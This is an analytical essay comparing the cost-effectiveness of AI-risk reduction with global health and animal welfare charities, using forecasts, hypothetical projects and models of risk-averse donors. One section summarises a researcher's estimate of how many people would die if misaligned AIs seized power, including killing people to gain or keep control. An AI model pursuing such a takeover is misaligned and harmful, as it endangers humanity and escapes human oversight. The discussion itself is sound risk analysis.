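The model also assumes that everyone gets the longer life if the launch succeeds. A commenter asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires did. The average life expectancy of eight billion people would then rise by a few hours, which could not justify any serious risk. Another commenter thought the model left out the worst outcomes, since a few people who controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Including outcomes worse than death would lower the highest risk worth taking.

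Others asked why Bostrom had ignored cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains after death in the hope of reviving them later. If a superintelligence could revive people frozen this way, fewer of the deaths during a delay would be permanent. Bostrom agreed that better cryonics would justify a longer wait, but noted that hardly anyone uses it.

He also conceded that 1,400 years was a somewhat arbitrary figure, chosen to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. The exact number matters less if people discount later years or value them less. In those cases, he said, launching immediately would not always be best, even if people could live for a billion years.

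### Safety research and delay

Technical safety research can help existing people without making them wait longer for AI, provided that it lowers the risk. A campaign for delay has to lower the risk enough to outweigh the loss to people who die before the launch.

Suppose the risk is 10% today and research lowers it by a tenth each year, so a one-year pause removes one percentage point. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, the pause would have to remove about 2.2 points to benefit existing people, so they would lose overall. With the actual death rate of about 0.8%, it would have to remove only about 0.6 points, so they would gain. Each further year of pause removes less risk, and after about four years existing people would lose by waiting longer.

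Very long delays are much harder to defend on this view. In Bostrom's model, only 29% of people alive today would survive a 50-year ban. Even if the ban removed all the risk, the average life expectancy of everyone alive today would be about 430 years. It would be 1,120 years if the launch came after eight months, with a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. If half of the people alive today survived the ban, which may be more realistic, the average with a ban would still be only about 740 years.

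A longtermist might gladly accept that loss to protect everyone who could live later. Two donors who both put AI first can therefore disagree about which groups to fund. A donor who counts only existing people, and expects AI to extend their lives greatly, has reason to fund technical research and perhaps efforts to secure a short pause before release. She may have reason to oppose a group that wants to stop AI development for generations, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If she doubts that AI will extend lives, the main objection to delay no longer applies, and she may have reason to support such a group.

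### How longer lives change the ranking

The chance of living for 1,400 years also affects how AI-risk work compares with other causes, though Bostrom does not discuss this effect. If preventing a catastrophe gives each person 1,400 more years instead of 40, it is worth 35 times as much. Earlier comparisons used 45 years, which makes the factor 31. Lowering the risk by a basis point then saves 1.12 billion years of life instead of 36 million.

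But a child saved by a bed net may also live to see the technology. Suppose she has a three-in-four chance of surviving until a successful launch. That chance alone is worth about 1,050 years, compared with the 80 years that saving her would otherwise add. Hens gain nothing, because they live for two years at most. Using titotal's figures of $50 per year of healthy life for bed nets and 50 cents for cage-free campaigns, the comparison changes as follows:

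| Comparison | Ordinary lifespans | With a 1,400-year prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Price per basis point at which AI-risk work ties with bed nets | $1.8 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Price per basis point at which it ties with cage-free campaigns | $18 million | $560 million |
| Cage-free campaigns compared with bed nets | 100 times as good | 8 times as good |

Longer lives improve the cost-effectiveness of AI-risk work by a factor of only 2.4 relative to bed nets, but by 31 relative to animal campaigns. At Benjamin Todd's optimistic price of $100 million per basis point, AI-risk work would go from being five or six times less cost-effective than cage-free campaigns to five or six times more. A donor could then put AI first while giving animals as much weight as Rethink Priorities does, and without counting people not yet born.

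She doesn't have to be sure that AI will extend lives, because at Todd's price AI-risk work ranks above cage-free campaigns if a successful launch has at least a 15% chance of giving people in general 1,400 more years. Valuing later years less, as Bostrom's curve does, cuts the multiplier from 35 to 14, which is still enough for AI-risk work to rank higher. Discounting at 3% a year cuts it to less than two, which puts cage-free campaigns well above AI-risk work.

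## What it costs to save a living person by reducing AI risk

Every near-term comparison so far has depended on what it costs to lower the risk from AI by a basis point. Eli Lifland's 2022 comparison, which gave future people no weight, needed that price too. These were his rough figures:

| Cause | Cost per human life saved, or the equivalent |
|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 |
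| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| GiveWell-style global health | $4,500 |

On these numbers, saving a life through global health costs twelve times as much as saving one by reducing AI risk, but some lines of the calculation are much less well supported than others.

### The AI line

Lifland started from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. He didn't know how many years of spending this meant, so he assumed 30, for a total of $3 billion. He took Ord's 10% as the risk this century and read the 1% as a relative cut:

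**$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1) = $375 per life**

That is ten basis points of risk at $300 million each. If 80,000 Hours meant an absolute cut of one percentage point, the cost per life saved falls to $37.50. If the money instead achieves only a tenth of what Lifland assumed, the cost rises to $3,750, slightly less than for GiveWell's charities. If it achieves a twelfth, the costs are equal.

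An earlier 80,000 Hours profile shows how uncertain the 1% estimate is. In 2017, Robert Wiblin estimated that doubling the effort on AI safety, which then received about $10 million a year, would reduce the risk by around 1%. Spending an extra $10 million a year for thirty years would have cost $300 million, a tenth of Lifland's total for the same effect. The two figures may be compatible, because a doubling costs more as the field grows, but both are judgements about research that nobody had yet done.

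Lifland said he was, if anything, more pessimistic than 80,000 Hours. He had heard much higher estimates from people in the field, but discounted them because thinking highly of their own work helps people keep going. Luke Muehlhauser, who made AI grants at Open Philanthropy, thought the true figure was substantially lower than Lifland's, given the projects available to fund.

### The other lines

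The animal figure comes from an estimate that animal charities do about ten times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities. A commenter pointed out that this estimate weighted animals by their neurons, which is close to the least favourable method for chickens. With titotal's multiple of 100, the cost would be $45, and animal charities would rank first by a wide margin.

For pandemics, Lifland used the $250 billion programme in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). They began with a World Bank estimate of the cost of bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards, which the bank expected to prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. They assumed that a century of this protection would cut extinction risk by only 1%, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a pathogen to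 defeat medical countermeasures. With Ord's 3% risk, the programme costs about $104,000 per life saved.

Lifland noted that Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered the 1% conservative, and supposed that the true cost might be 10 to 100 times lower. He chose the most favourable end of that range, $1,000, partly because the same work would prevent smaller pandemics. Preventing smaller pandemics accounts for only part of the reduction. If the world would otherwise suffer one pandemic this century as deadly as the 1918 flu, which killed more than 50 million people, a one-in-five chance of preventing it would save 10 million lives on average. The cut in extinction risk adds 2.4 million, bringing the cost to about $20,000 per life. Reaching $1,000 would take a programme 20 times cheaper. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think cheaper ways to reduce the worst risks probably exist, since their programme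 was a general upgrade of health systems.

Lifland's nuclear estimate has two faults. He knew of no estimate of how far money reduces the risk of nuclear war, so he used his pandemic price and assumed that $25 billion would cut the risk by 1%. But his chosen pandemic figure of $1,000 per life implies that a 1% cut costs only $2.4 billion. At that price, preventing nuclear war would cost $120 per life, less than reducing AI risk. He also combined a 40% chance of any nuclear war with the five billion deaths expected from a full-scale one. Ord's estimate of the chance of a full-scale war, which Shulman and Thornley use, is 5%. Correcting both inputs gives $960 per life, which is close to Lifland's original figure only because the two errors nearly cancel.

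The table should not include the line for existential risk in general. It comes from the Forum user Linch, who proposed a fund that would pay between $100 million and $1 billion for each basis point of risk reduction. A commenter objected that being willing to pay a price doesn't mean anyone is selling at it. If GiveWell announced that it would fund any charity able to save a life for $500, that would not make such a charity exist. Linch replied that work on existential risk could still turn out to be that cheap, but said the numbers came largely from an afternoon of clear thinking. Some of the projects Linch had in mind would also help survivors rebuild after a disaster, which saves few of the people alive today.

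The forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* for the charity evaluator SoGive and published it years later, in 2026. He illustrates the mistake of confusing value with price by recalling that he once worked out that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he could buy an excellent pair for under $500. The value of reducing existential risk by a basis point can differ from its price by just as much. The proposals he collected range from $100 million to more than $70 billion per basis point, largely because people were answering different questions.

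### What Lifland concluded

Lifland judged the causes about equally cost-effective, meaning within a factor of 10 to 100 of one another, because the estimates were too rough to separate them further. To rank existential risk well above the other causes without giving weight to future people, a donor would need a firm view on how much a donation reduces the risk and how much animals matter morally.

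He was also suspicious that the opposite view recommends working on AI risk whether you care about future people as much as present ones or not at all. Such a large difference in values ought to change at least some decisions, so when it appears to change nothing, people may be defending a choice they had already made. One cause could still be the best choice under both sets of values. Few funders had worked on AI risk, and the best opportunities in a neglected field can be very good.

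### Catastrophes that come late

Another commenter noticed a further problem with all of Lifland's figures for humans. Lifland counted eight billion victims no matter when the catastrophe happens, although a later one would kill fewer of the people alive now.

A simple model gives the size of the correction. Suppose that people alive today have anywhere from 0 to 90 years left, spread evenly, which averages 45. After *t* years, a share of 1 − *t*/90 of them are still alive, with (90 − *t*)/2 years left on average. Preventing a catastrophe at that point therefore saves this many years for each person alive today:

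**(1 − *t*/90) × (90 − *t*)/2**

The table applies this to Lifland's AI figure, starting from 2026:

| Year of catastrophe | Share of today's people still alive | Average years they have left | Cost per life | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 90% | 40.5 | $420 | $10 |
| 2050 | 73% | 33 | $510 | $15 |
| 2075 | 46% | 20.5 | $820 | $40 |
| 2100 | 18% | 8 | $2,100 | $260 |

GiveWell's charities save a year of life for about $56. On Lifland's assumptions, AI-risk work costs less than that if the catastrophe it prevents would have happened before about 2080, and more if it would have happened later. If the catastrophe is equally likely in every year of the century, the average cost is about $28 per year of life. That makes AI-risk work about twice as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, compared with twelve times in the original table.

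Someone who also counts people in the next few generations can ignore most of this correction, because those people will replace the members of today's population who die.

### How soon, and how likely

Current forecasts suggest that much of the danger would come early. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, AI experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They considered a world in which AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains an assistant to human workers, and one in which it rapidly comes to match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median answers were:

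| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In both cases, about half of the century's risk comes before 2050. If the risk of extinction follows the same pattern, preventing a catastrophe saves people alive today about 22 years each. That is half of the 45 years they would lose in a catastrophe tomorrow, but well above the 13.5 years implied by spreading the risk evenly over the century. Lifland's AI figure becomes roughly $570 per life, or $17 per year of life, about a third of the figure for bed nets.

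The experts may also expect powerful AI too late. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), conducted in April and May, they gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The term meant a system that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The experts' median date for its arrival, if it does arrive, was 2050, and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) gave 2047. The experts also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

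A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is much less bad than extinction, and people disagree far more about how likely extinction is. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a post by a first-year university student, collects several estimates. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and experts on existential risks and related subjects put it at 3%. In a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was 5%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger discussed it with each other. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

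The next table shows how these estimates change the result of Lifland's calculation, before any correction for timing. It treats every catastrophe as killing everyone, although some of the forecasts also cover outcomes that people would survive.

| Who gave the estimate | Risk by 2100 | Cost per life if $3 billion removes 1% of the risk | If it removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the joint study | 0.12% | $31,000 | $310,000 |
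| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | $9,900 | $99,000 |
| Experts, 2022 | 3% | $1,250 | $12,500 |
| AI researchers | 5% | $750 | $7,500 |
| Concerned group in the joint study | 20% | $190 | $1,900 |

If the money removes 1% of AI risk, it saves a living person for less than GiveWell's charities do as long as the risk is above about 0.8%. Most AI experts think the risk is that high, but most superforecasters in the tournament did not. If the money removes only 0.1% of the risk, the threshold rises to about 8%, and only people who are already very worried about AI think the risk is above that. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers working on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100. But people usually join that field because they think the risk is high, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is.

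A near-termist should also count catastrophes well short of extinction. If the experts are right about the rapid scenario, spending $3 billion to prevent 1% of catastrophes that each kill 10% of humanity would save an expected 800,000 lives, at $3,750 each. In the slow scenario, each life would cost about $19,000. A catastrophe must kill at least 10% of humanity to meet the survey's definition, so the true cost per life would be lower if the same spending were equally effective against deadlier ones.

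### How many people a takeover would kill

The figure of eight billion deaths may be too high even if the catastrophe happened tomorrow. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized power, about half of the people alive would die in expectation, and that there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction.

He agrees that AIs with complete power and no interest in human survival would probably kill everyone, most likely as a side effect of building industry on a vast scale. But he thinks that sparing people would delay that industry by less than a year, and probably by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually control, so even a very slight wish to keep people alive could be enough. He gives about a 70% chance that AIs would have such a wish, or some outside reason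 to act as if they did, and would act on it. Many people could still die in the takeover itself, since killing them might help the AIs win or keep power.

One reader accepted the structure of this argument but put the chance that AIs would care about people even a little at no more than 10–15%. He thought that training an AI to value people in a way that survives a takeover would require most of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. If he is right, the figure of eight billion is close to correct.

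Greenblatt's estimate implies that reducing takeover risk by one basis point saves 400,000 lives in expectation instead of 800,000, which doubles Lifland's cost per life to $750. Greenblatt says disagreements of this size shouldn't change what people do, because a takeover would be terrible for humanity's future even if everyone survived it. That is reasonable for a longtermist. The difference matters more to a donor who counts only people alive today, though she may also count the harm to those who survive under AI rule.

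### The break-even price

At $4,500 per life, the break-even price is $3.6 billion per basis point. Forum user Khorton reached almost the same figure, $3.5 billion, when Linch asked what people would pay.

The corrections above make the target harder to reach. If half of the risk comes before 2050, reducing it by one basis point saves about 18 million years of life for people alive today. GiveWell's charities could save as many years for about $1 billion, so work on AI risk breaks even at that price per basis point. If a takeover would kill only half of the people alive at the time, the break-even price falls to about $500 million per basis point of takeover risk.

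Several people have published numbers to compare with these:

| Source | Price per basis point | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | A guess at what the AI safety field has achieved so far |
| Todd, first percentage point | $100 million | A guess |
| Rethink Priorities' default settings | $130 million to $330 million | A hypothetical project |
| Lifland | $300 million | 80,000 Hours' 1% |
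| Greaves and MacAskill | $10 billion | A deliberately cautious assumption |

Most of these prices are below $500 million, and if they are anywhere near correct, AI-risk work saves the living more cheaply than bed nets do. It would be a mistake to treat them as five pieces of evidence, however. All of them rest on somebody's judgement of how much risk the money removes. Rethink Priorities chose its settings to show how its model compares projects, and did not claim that a real charity performs that well. (Sempere lists those settings at $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, but the inputs he quotes, $8 billion to $20 billion for a cut of 0.6 percentage points, give the much higher figures in the table.)

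Sempere is the most explicit about his reasoning. He assumed that the AI safety community has so far removed between 0.01 and 2 percentage points of existential risk, and that it contains 300 to 10,000 people who have worked for an average of three to seven years and cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year each. The median result is about $27 million per basis point, or $33 per life if the catastrophe would kill everyone. The cost per person and the time worked are fairly easy to check. He reasoned only that the reduction in risk was more than negligible and definitely below 5 percentage points, and then settled on 2 as a sensible maximum. If the field has removed only 0.001 percentage points, the price per life is at least ten times what his assumptions would give for the same total spending.

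He also considered only the good the field has done. He acknowledges that it may have made matters worse overall, because people worried about AI helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted competitors less interested in safety. If so, funding more of the same work would lead to deaths and would not be worthwhile at any price per basis point. Sempere thinks technical research is relatively unlikely to do harm, and that it is probably too late to avoid drawing attention to AI.

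In his post on AI safety careers, the student concludes that one new researcher does as much good as giving GiveWell $5.1 million a year, assuming a 0.75% risk of catastrophe. But the calculation counts about 90 billion people, most of them unborn. With only the eight billion alive today, the figure falls to about $450,000 a year, still three to six times what Sempere thinks a researcher costs. The student assumed that each doubling of research effort removes 5% of the risk, and admitted that nobody has measured this. He also took the 0.75% from a forecast that he credited to the wrong people. The forecasters he named had said 25%. He now recommends the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

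A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* mentioned another set of Rethink Priorities' defaults, for a small project on AI misalignment. Under these defaults, the project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it does have one, a 30% chance of making things worse. If the harm would be as large as the benefit, counting it reduces the expected value by more than 40%. This correction is modest compared with the uncertainty about the price, but it grows quickly as the chance of harm approaches one half.

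### Evidence from actual charities

A donor choosing a charity wants to know what that organisation achieves. Some funders estimate this. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, uses such estimates to compare grants. But one contributor to *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a discussion on the Forum, said that large funders have little reason to publish their analyses, because they will receive money either way and public criticism causes trouble in a field where most people know each other. The charity funder Manifund has published an analysis of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety, and said in April 2026 that it had no others planned. Even with a good estimate of what those videos achieve, the donor would still have to work out how much a better-informed viewer lowers the risk of extinction.

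In a 2025 review of 34 areas and 77 organisations for Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens recommends talking to policymakers and drafting legislation, mainly because far more money goes to research. He doesn't estimate how many lives a dollar saves this way. He thinks technical research and policy both "seem unlikely to work" as ways to prevent extinction, although he is more hopeful about policy. Work with a small chance of success can still cost less than $500 million per basis point. If $10 billion of advocacy had a 1% chance of removing a fifth of a 10% risk, it would lower the risk by two basis points on average, at $5 billion each, and would cost more per life saved than bed nets. If $100 million could buy the same chance, each basis point would cost $50 million, and advocacy would be far cheaper than bed nets per life saved.

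Better evidence is possible for the early steps. Sempere suggests comparing applicants a research fellowship barely accepted with those it barely rejected, to see whether the fellowship changed their careers. Researchers could also study whether lobbying gets safety laws passed. A donor could use these studies to work out what it costs to produce another researcher or another law, but she would still have to estimate how much risk each removes.

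## Counting the next few generations, and donors who dislike risk

Donors can count the next few generations if they think counting only people alive now is too narrow but don't want to rely on the distant future. Laura Duffy tested this position for Rethink Priorities in 2023 and called it the common-sense case for spending on existential risk, because it doesn't rely on a time of perils or on humanity settling space.

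Duffy gave equal weight to everyone who will live in the next 120 to 180 years. She was in her early twenties and expected any grandchildren to be born in about 40 years and live for 80, which gives the lower figure. The upper figure covers her great-great-grandchildren, who would be born in about 100 years and die in about 180. She assumed that the population and the quality of life would stay at today's level or rise slightly. When she estimated the value of preventing a catastrophe, she left out animals and everyone who would live after this period.

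### Twelve hypothetical projects

Duffy did not estimate what any real organisation achieves. She made up twelve projects that each cost $100 million, and varied four things: the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the amount of risk a success removes, and the size of a backfire compared with a success. A backfire is 0.1 to 1 times as large as a success in the projects with a 20% chance of having an effect, and 0.1 to 0.6 times as large in the rest. The table gives the other assumptions and the results, with risk in basis points per $1 billion:

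| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance the effect is good | Risk removed by a success | Expected reduction | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 1–10 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1–10 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 1–10 | 3.2 | 374 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844 |
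| 8 | 90% | 55% | 5–15 | 3.5 | 422 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50–150 | 72 | 8,525 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 500–1,000 | 55 | 6,320 |

In scenario 4, a success reduces risk by about 2 basis points per $1 billion on average. The project has an 81% chance of succeeding and a 9% chance of a backfire about 0.3 times as large, so the expected reduction is 0.81 × 2 − 0.09 × 0.3 × 2, or about 1.6 basis points.

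Duffy rated each scenario by how many of its assumptions favour existential-risk work. She considered scenarios 1 to 5 plausible, 6 to 9 possible but not conservative, and 10 to 12 implausible. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk about the study, Clatterbuck (2024) said that researchers in the field typically expect an effective project to remove between 0.1 and 10 basis points of risk per $1 billion. These are researchers' opinions of their own field, but they at least show that scenarios 10 to 12 are far more optimistic than the researchers themselves.

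### How the projects compare with nets, hens and shrimp

Duffy compared these projects with malaria nets, cage-free campaigns and two ways of helping farmed shrimp. One pays for machines that stun shrimp before slaughter, and the other, a hypothetical project, reduces harmful ammonia in their water. For animals she used two sets of welfare ranges, one close to Rethink Priorities' estimates and one much lower. Assuming hens are sentient, their welfare range averages 0.29 in the high set and is between 0.01 and 0.04 in the low set.

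| Intervention | DALYs averted per $1,000, high welfare ranges | Low welfare ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing ammonia for shrimp | 1,471 | 18.5 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 1,132 | 73 |
| Stunning shrimp | 38 | 0.5 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 19 | 19 |

Because the inputs are so rough, Duffy treats two options as comparable unless one is at least ten times as good as the other. By that standard, an existential-risk project clearly beats malaria nets if it removes more than about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion. A short calculation gives nearly the same threshold. Eight billion people living for 150 years is 1.2 trillion years of life, and a basis point of that is 120 million. At 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, the project saves:

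**1.5 × 120 million ÷ 1 million = 180 years of life per $1,000**

(There are a million lots of $1,000 in $1 billion.) The result is a little under ten times the 19 DALYs from nets. To equal the nets, a project needs to remove about 0.16 basis points of risk per $1 billion, or one basis point for roughly $6 billion. The figure is about $1.8 billion per basis point when only the 45 years left to people alive today count. Counting the next few generations therefore makes AI-risk work about three times as valuable, a much smaller gain than longtermists get from counting everyone who could ever live.

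The calculation closely matches Duffy's results, which suggests that her model counts nearly all of the 150 years as saved when a catastrophe is prevented. If the catastrophe would have come halfway through that period, preventing it would save only 75 years per person, and the threshold would double to 3 basis points. For a catastrophe in 2050, the years saved would fall by only about a sixth.

A cage-free campaign is much harder to beat than nets. With the high welfare range for hens, only scenario 11 is more than ten times as good as the campaign, and the campaign does more good than any of the nine scenarios Duffy thought at least possible. With the low range, scenarios 7 and 9 are more than ten times as good as the campaign, and scenario 4 is between two and three times as good.

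### Lifland's AI estimate on the same scale

None of the twelve scenarios is specifically about AI, but Eli Lifland's estimate is easy to convert to Duffy's scale, though neither of them did so. Lifland assumed that $3 billion would remove ten basis points of AI risk, or about 3.3 per $1 billion. Counting the next 150 years, this comes to 3.3 × 120, or about 400 DALYs per $1,000. Counting only people alive now, with an average of 40 years left, it comes to about 107.

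Both figures are higher than the 19 for malaria nets, and both fall between the low and high figures for hens:

| Option | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Cage-free campaigns, high welfare range | 1,132 |
| AI risk, next few generations | 400 |
| AI risk, people alive now | 107 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low welfare range | 73 |
| Malaria nets | 19 |

A donor who accepts Lifland's guess must therefore decide how much a hen can suffer to rank the two causes. Scaling down Duffy's high figure puts hens and AI work level at a welfare range of about 0.1 if the next few generations count, and about 0.03 if only people alive now do. Between these values, the ranking also depends on whether she counts the next few generations. If she puts the range at 0.05, roughly what the square root of neuron counts gives, she should rank hens first if she counts only people alive now, and AI first if she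 also counts the next few generations.

Lifland's guess could easily be wrong by more than the gap between these options. If the money removes a tenth as much risk as he assumed, AI work averts 40 DALYs per $1,000 over the next few generations. That is still about twice as many as nets avert, but fewer than work on hens averts, even using the low welfare range. If we count only people alive today, AI work averts 11, fewer than nets do.

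An older estimate is far more pessimistic. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, which also counts only people now alive, gives a mean cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, or about 0.1 years per $1,000. It assumes a 1% risk of extinction this century, which spending $1 billion every year would cut to 0.99%. That is $100 billion per basis point, more than 300 times Lifland's price. The assumption about spending comes from work on biosecurity, so the estimate is weak evidence about AI. But it shows how easily someone can reach the opposite conclusion while still counting only people now alive.

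### Donors who want their own money to make a difference

All these figures are expected values. A 1% chance of saving 1,200 people has an expected value of 12 lives, which is better than the 9.9 from a 99% chance of saving ten. Many people would still save the ten. Duffy examined the reasons a donor might have for such choices in a companion report, Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*

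One reason is that the donor wants her own money to do some good, and especially not to do harm. Duffy modelled this with a version of a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which ranks a donation's possible results from worst to best and gives extra weight to the worse ones. Duffy describes the strength of the aversion with a choice between saving ten people for certain and a chance of saving 1,000. Someone who goes by expected value would take any chance above 1%, but a cautious donor might want 2% or 3%.

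A simple way to model such a donor is to raise the probability of doing at least a given amount of good to a power slightly above one. A power of 1.18 turns 2% into 1%, so it describes someone who needs a 2% chance where a risk-neutral donor would need 1%. But it shrinks tiny probabilities by a much larger factor, turning 2.2 in a million into about 0.2 in a million. Harm gets slightly more than its full weight, because the power also lowers the donor's near-certain probability of avoiding harm.

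The next table applies this rule to scenarios 1 and 4. It assumes that a success removes 2 basis points per $1 billion, so a $100 million project removes 0.2. The weights are in chances per million:

| Donor | Scenario 1: preventing a catastrophe | Scenario 1: causing one | Scenario 4: preventing a catastrophe | Scenario 4: causing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by expected value | 2.2 | 0.7 | 16 | 0.5 |
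| Needs a 2% chance | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Needs a 3% chance | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

In scenario 1, where 45% of effects are bad, the project is three times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one. The donor who needs a 2% chance still thinks it worse than doing nothing. In scenario 4, the ratio is much better and the project passes her test, but it fails the test of the donor who needs a 3% chance.

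Duffy's fuller simulations follow the same pattern. Slight aversion of this kind made every project with a 45% chance of backfiring worse than doing nothing. Projects with a 10% chance could still be better than doing nothing under small to moderate aversion, but even a little aversion put most of the plausible ones within a factor of ten of malaria nets. In the companion report, which models two other existential-risk projects over longer periods, a donor who needs a 3% chance should fund neither.

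Duffy also tried a rule that becomes more cautious as the stakes rise. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* gives the formula. Under the setting she calls moderate, a gain of 100 units gets a weight of about 0.39 and an equal loss gets 1.61, so the loss counts about four times as much as the gain. At a million units, the loss counts nine times as much. Preventing extinction involves larger gains and losses than any other cause, so this rule especially penalizes extinction-prevention projects that might backfire.

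Other causes can fail the same tests. Duffy estimated that a campaign for road-safety laws in poor countries had about a 24% chance of succeeding and roughly the same expected value as malaria nets. Low to moderate aversion to having no effect cut the campaign's value relative to the nets by at least half. Cage-free campaigns did much better, because hens are very likely to be sentient and the campaigns have a record of success. They scored worse than doing nothing in only one test, which used the highest setting of the rule that becomes more cautious as the stakes rise.

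### Donors who distrust the probabilities

The donor in the last table gets no credit for lowering the risk of a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. Another donor might think lowering the risk is valuable in itself, as wearing a seat belt is on a journey that ends safely. If she knew exactly how much risk a project removed, she could go by its expected value, but she may not trust any single estimate.

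Suppose a lobbying campaign lowers the risk by 3 basis points according to one analysis and raises it by 1 according to another, equally credible one. The average is a reduction of 1 basis point. A donor who dislikes this uncertainty, an attitude philosophers call ambiguity aversion, might give three-quarters of the weight to the worse analysis. The campaign is then worth 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0. If the analyses of a health charity range from 10 to 30 DALYs averted per $1,000, the same weights lower its value only from 20 to 15.

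It is much more favorable to a well-designed AI project. Scenarios 4, 6 and 7, which are likely to have an effect and unlikely to backfire, kept a high value at both levels Duffy tested. Scenarios 3, 5 and 8 usually have an effect, but often a bad one. They stayed better than nothing, but none was ten times as good as nets. Scenarios 1, 2, 9 and 12, which have a low chance of any effect and a high chance of backfiring, lost value at the lower level and were mostly worse than nothing at the higher one.

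So whether an AI project helps or harms matters more to a cautious donor than how large its effect could be. Scenario 9 has nearly the same expected value as scenario 7, because its rare successes are ten times as large, but she should much prefer scenario 7. An organisation that might speed up AI development while trying to make it safer has to show that a speed-up is unlikely, even if its potential benefits are enormous.

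### Donors who most want to avoid the worst outcomes

Risk aversion can also favour AI-risk work. Some donors care less about what their own money achieves than about how badly things could turn out for the world. They might prefer a 1% chance of saving 900 people to a 99% chance of saving ten, even though the first option saves fewer lives in expectation (9 instead of 9.9), because 900 deaths would be so much worse than ten.

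Suppose the world is worth 100 units if humanity survives and nothing if it does not, and the chance of survival is 90%. One donation raises that chance to 91%, and another makes the world one unit better whether or not humanity survives. Each adds one unit of expected value. A donor who wants to avoid the worst outcome might square the chance of survival before multiplying it by 100, which makes the world worth 81 units at 90% and about 82.8 at 91%. She would then value the first donation at about 1.8 units and the second at one.

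Buchak's theory counted against AI-risk work earlier, but here it counts in its favor because the donor ranks states of the world instead of the effects of her gift. Extinction is among the worst states, so she gives extra weight to making it less likely.

Duffy's model has eight possible states, depending on whether hens are sentient and suffering, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe happens. When the donor especially wanted to avoid the worst outcomes, the existential-risk projects did better relative to the other causes, but Duffy's main conclusions didn't change. Cage-free campaigns still compared well with most of the plausible projects, because a world with billions of suffering hens is also very bad. If the donor also distrusted the probabilities, the projects likely to backfire could again be worse than doing nothing.

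The argument also assumes that extinction is the worst that could happen. Pettigrew (2022) points out that efforts to secure a long happy future also make a long miserable one somewhat more likely. If the miserable future is bad enough, a risk-averse person should prefer extinction. Pettigrew develops this argument to examine how people might resist it. It also has less force over 150 years than over millions. But a donor who thinks farmed animals' suffering already outweighs human happiness can't assume that survival avoids the worst outcome.

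### How much caution is reasonable

Duffy's results depend on how cautious a donor is, and there is little evidence about how cautious donors should be. She said she based the levels of caution she considered reasonable on her own intuition and a Twitter poll.

A commenter on the Rethink Priorities report on risk aversion objected to the whole idea of donors being risk-averse. Economists usually explain risk aversion by saying that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many, but the thousandth life saved is worth as much as the first. A donor who refuses a gamble that would save more lives on average therefore needs another reason. She may understandably want to know that she personally made a difference, but that matters more to her than to the people she might save. Distrust of the estimates is a better reason, because the probabilities in this field are guesses.

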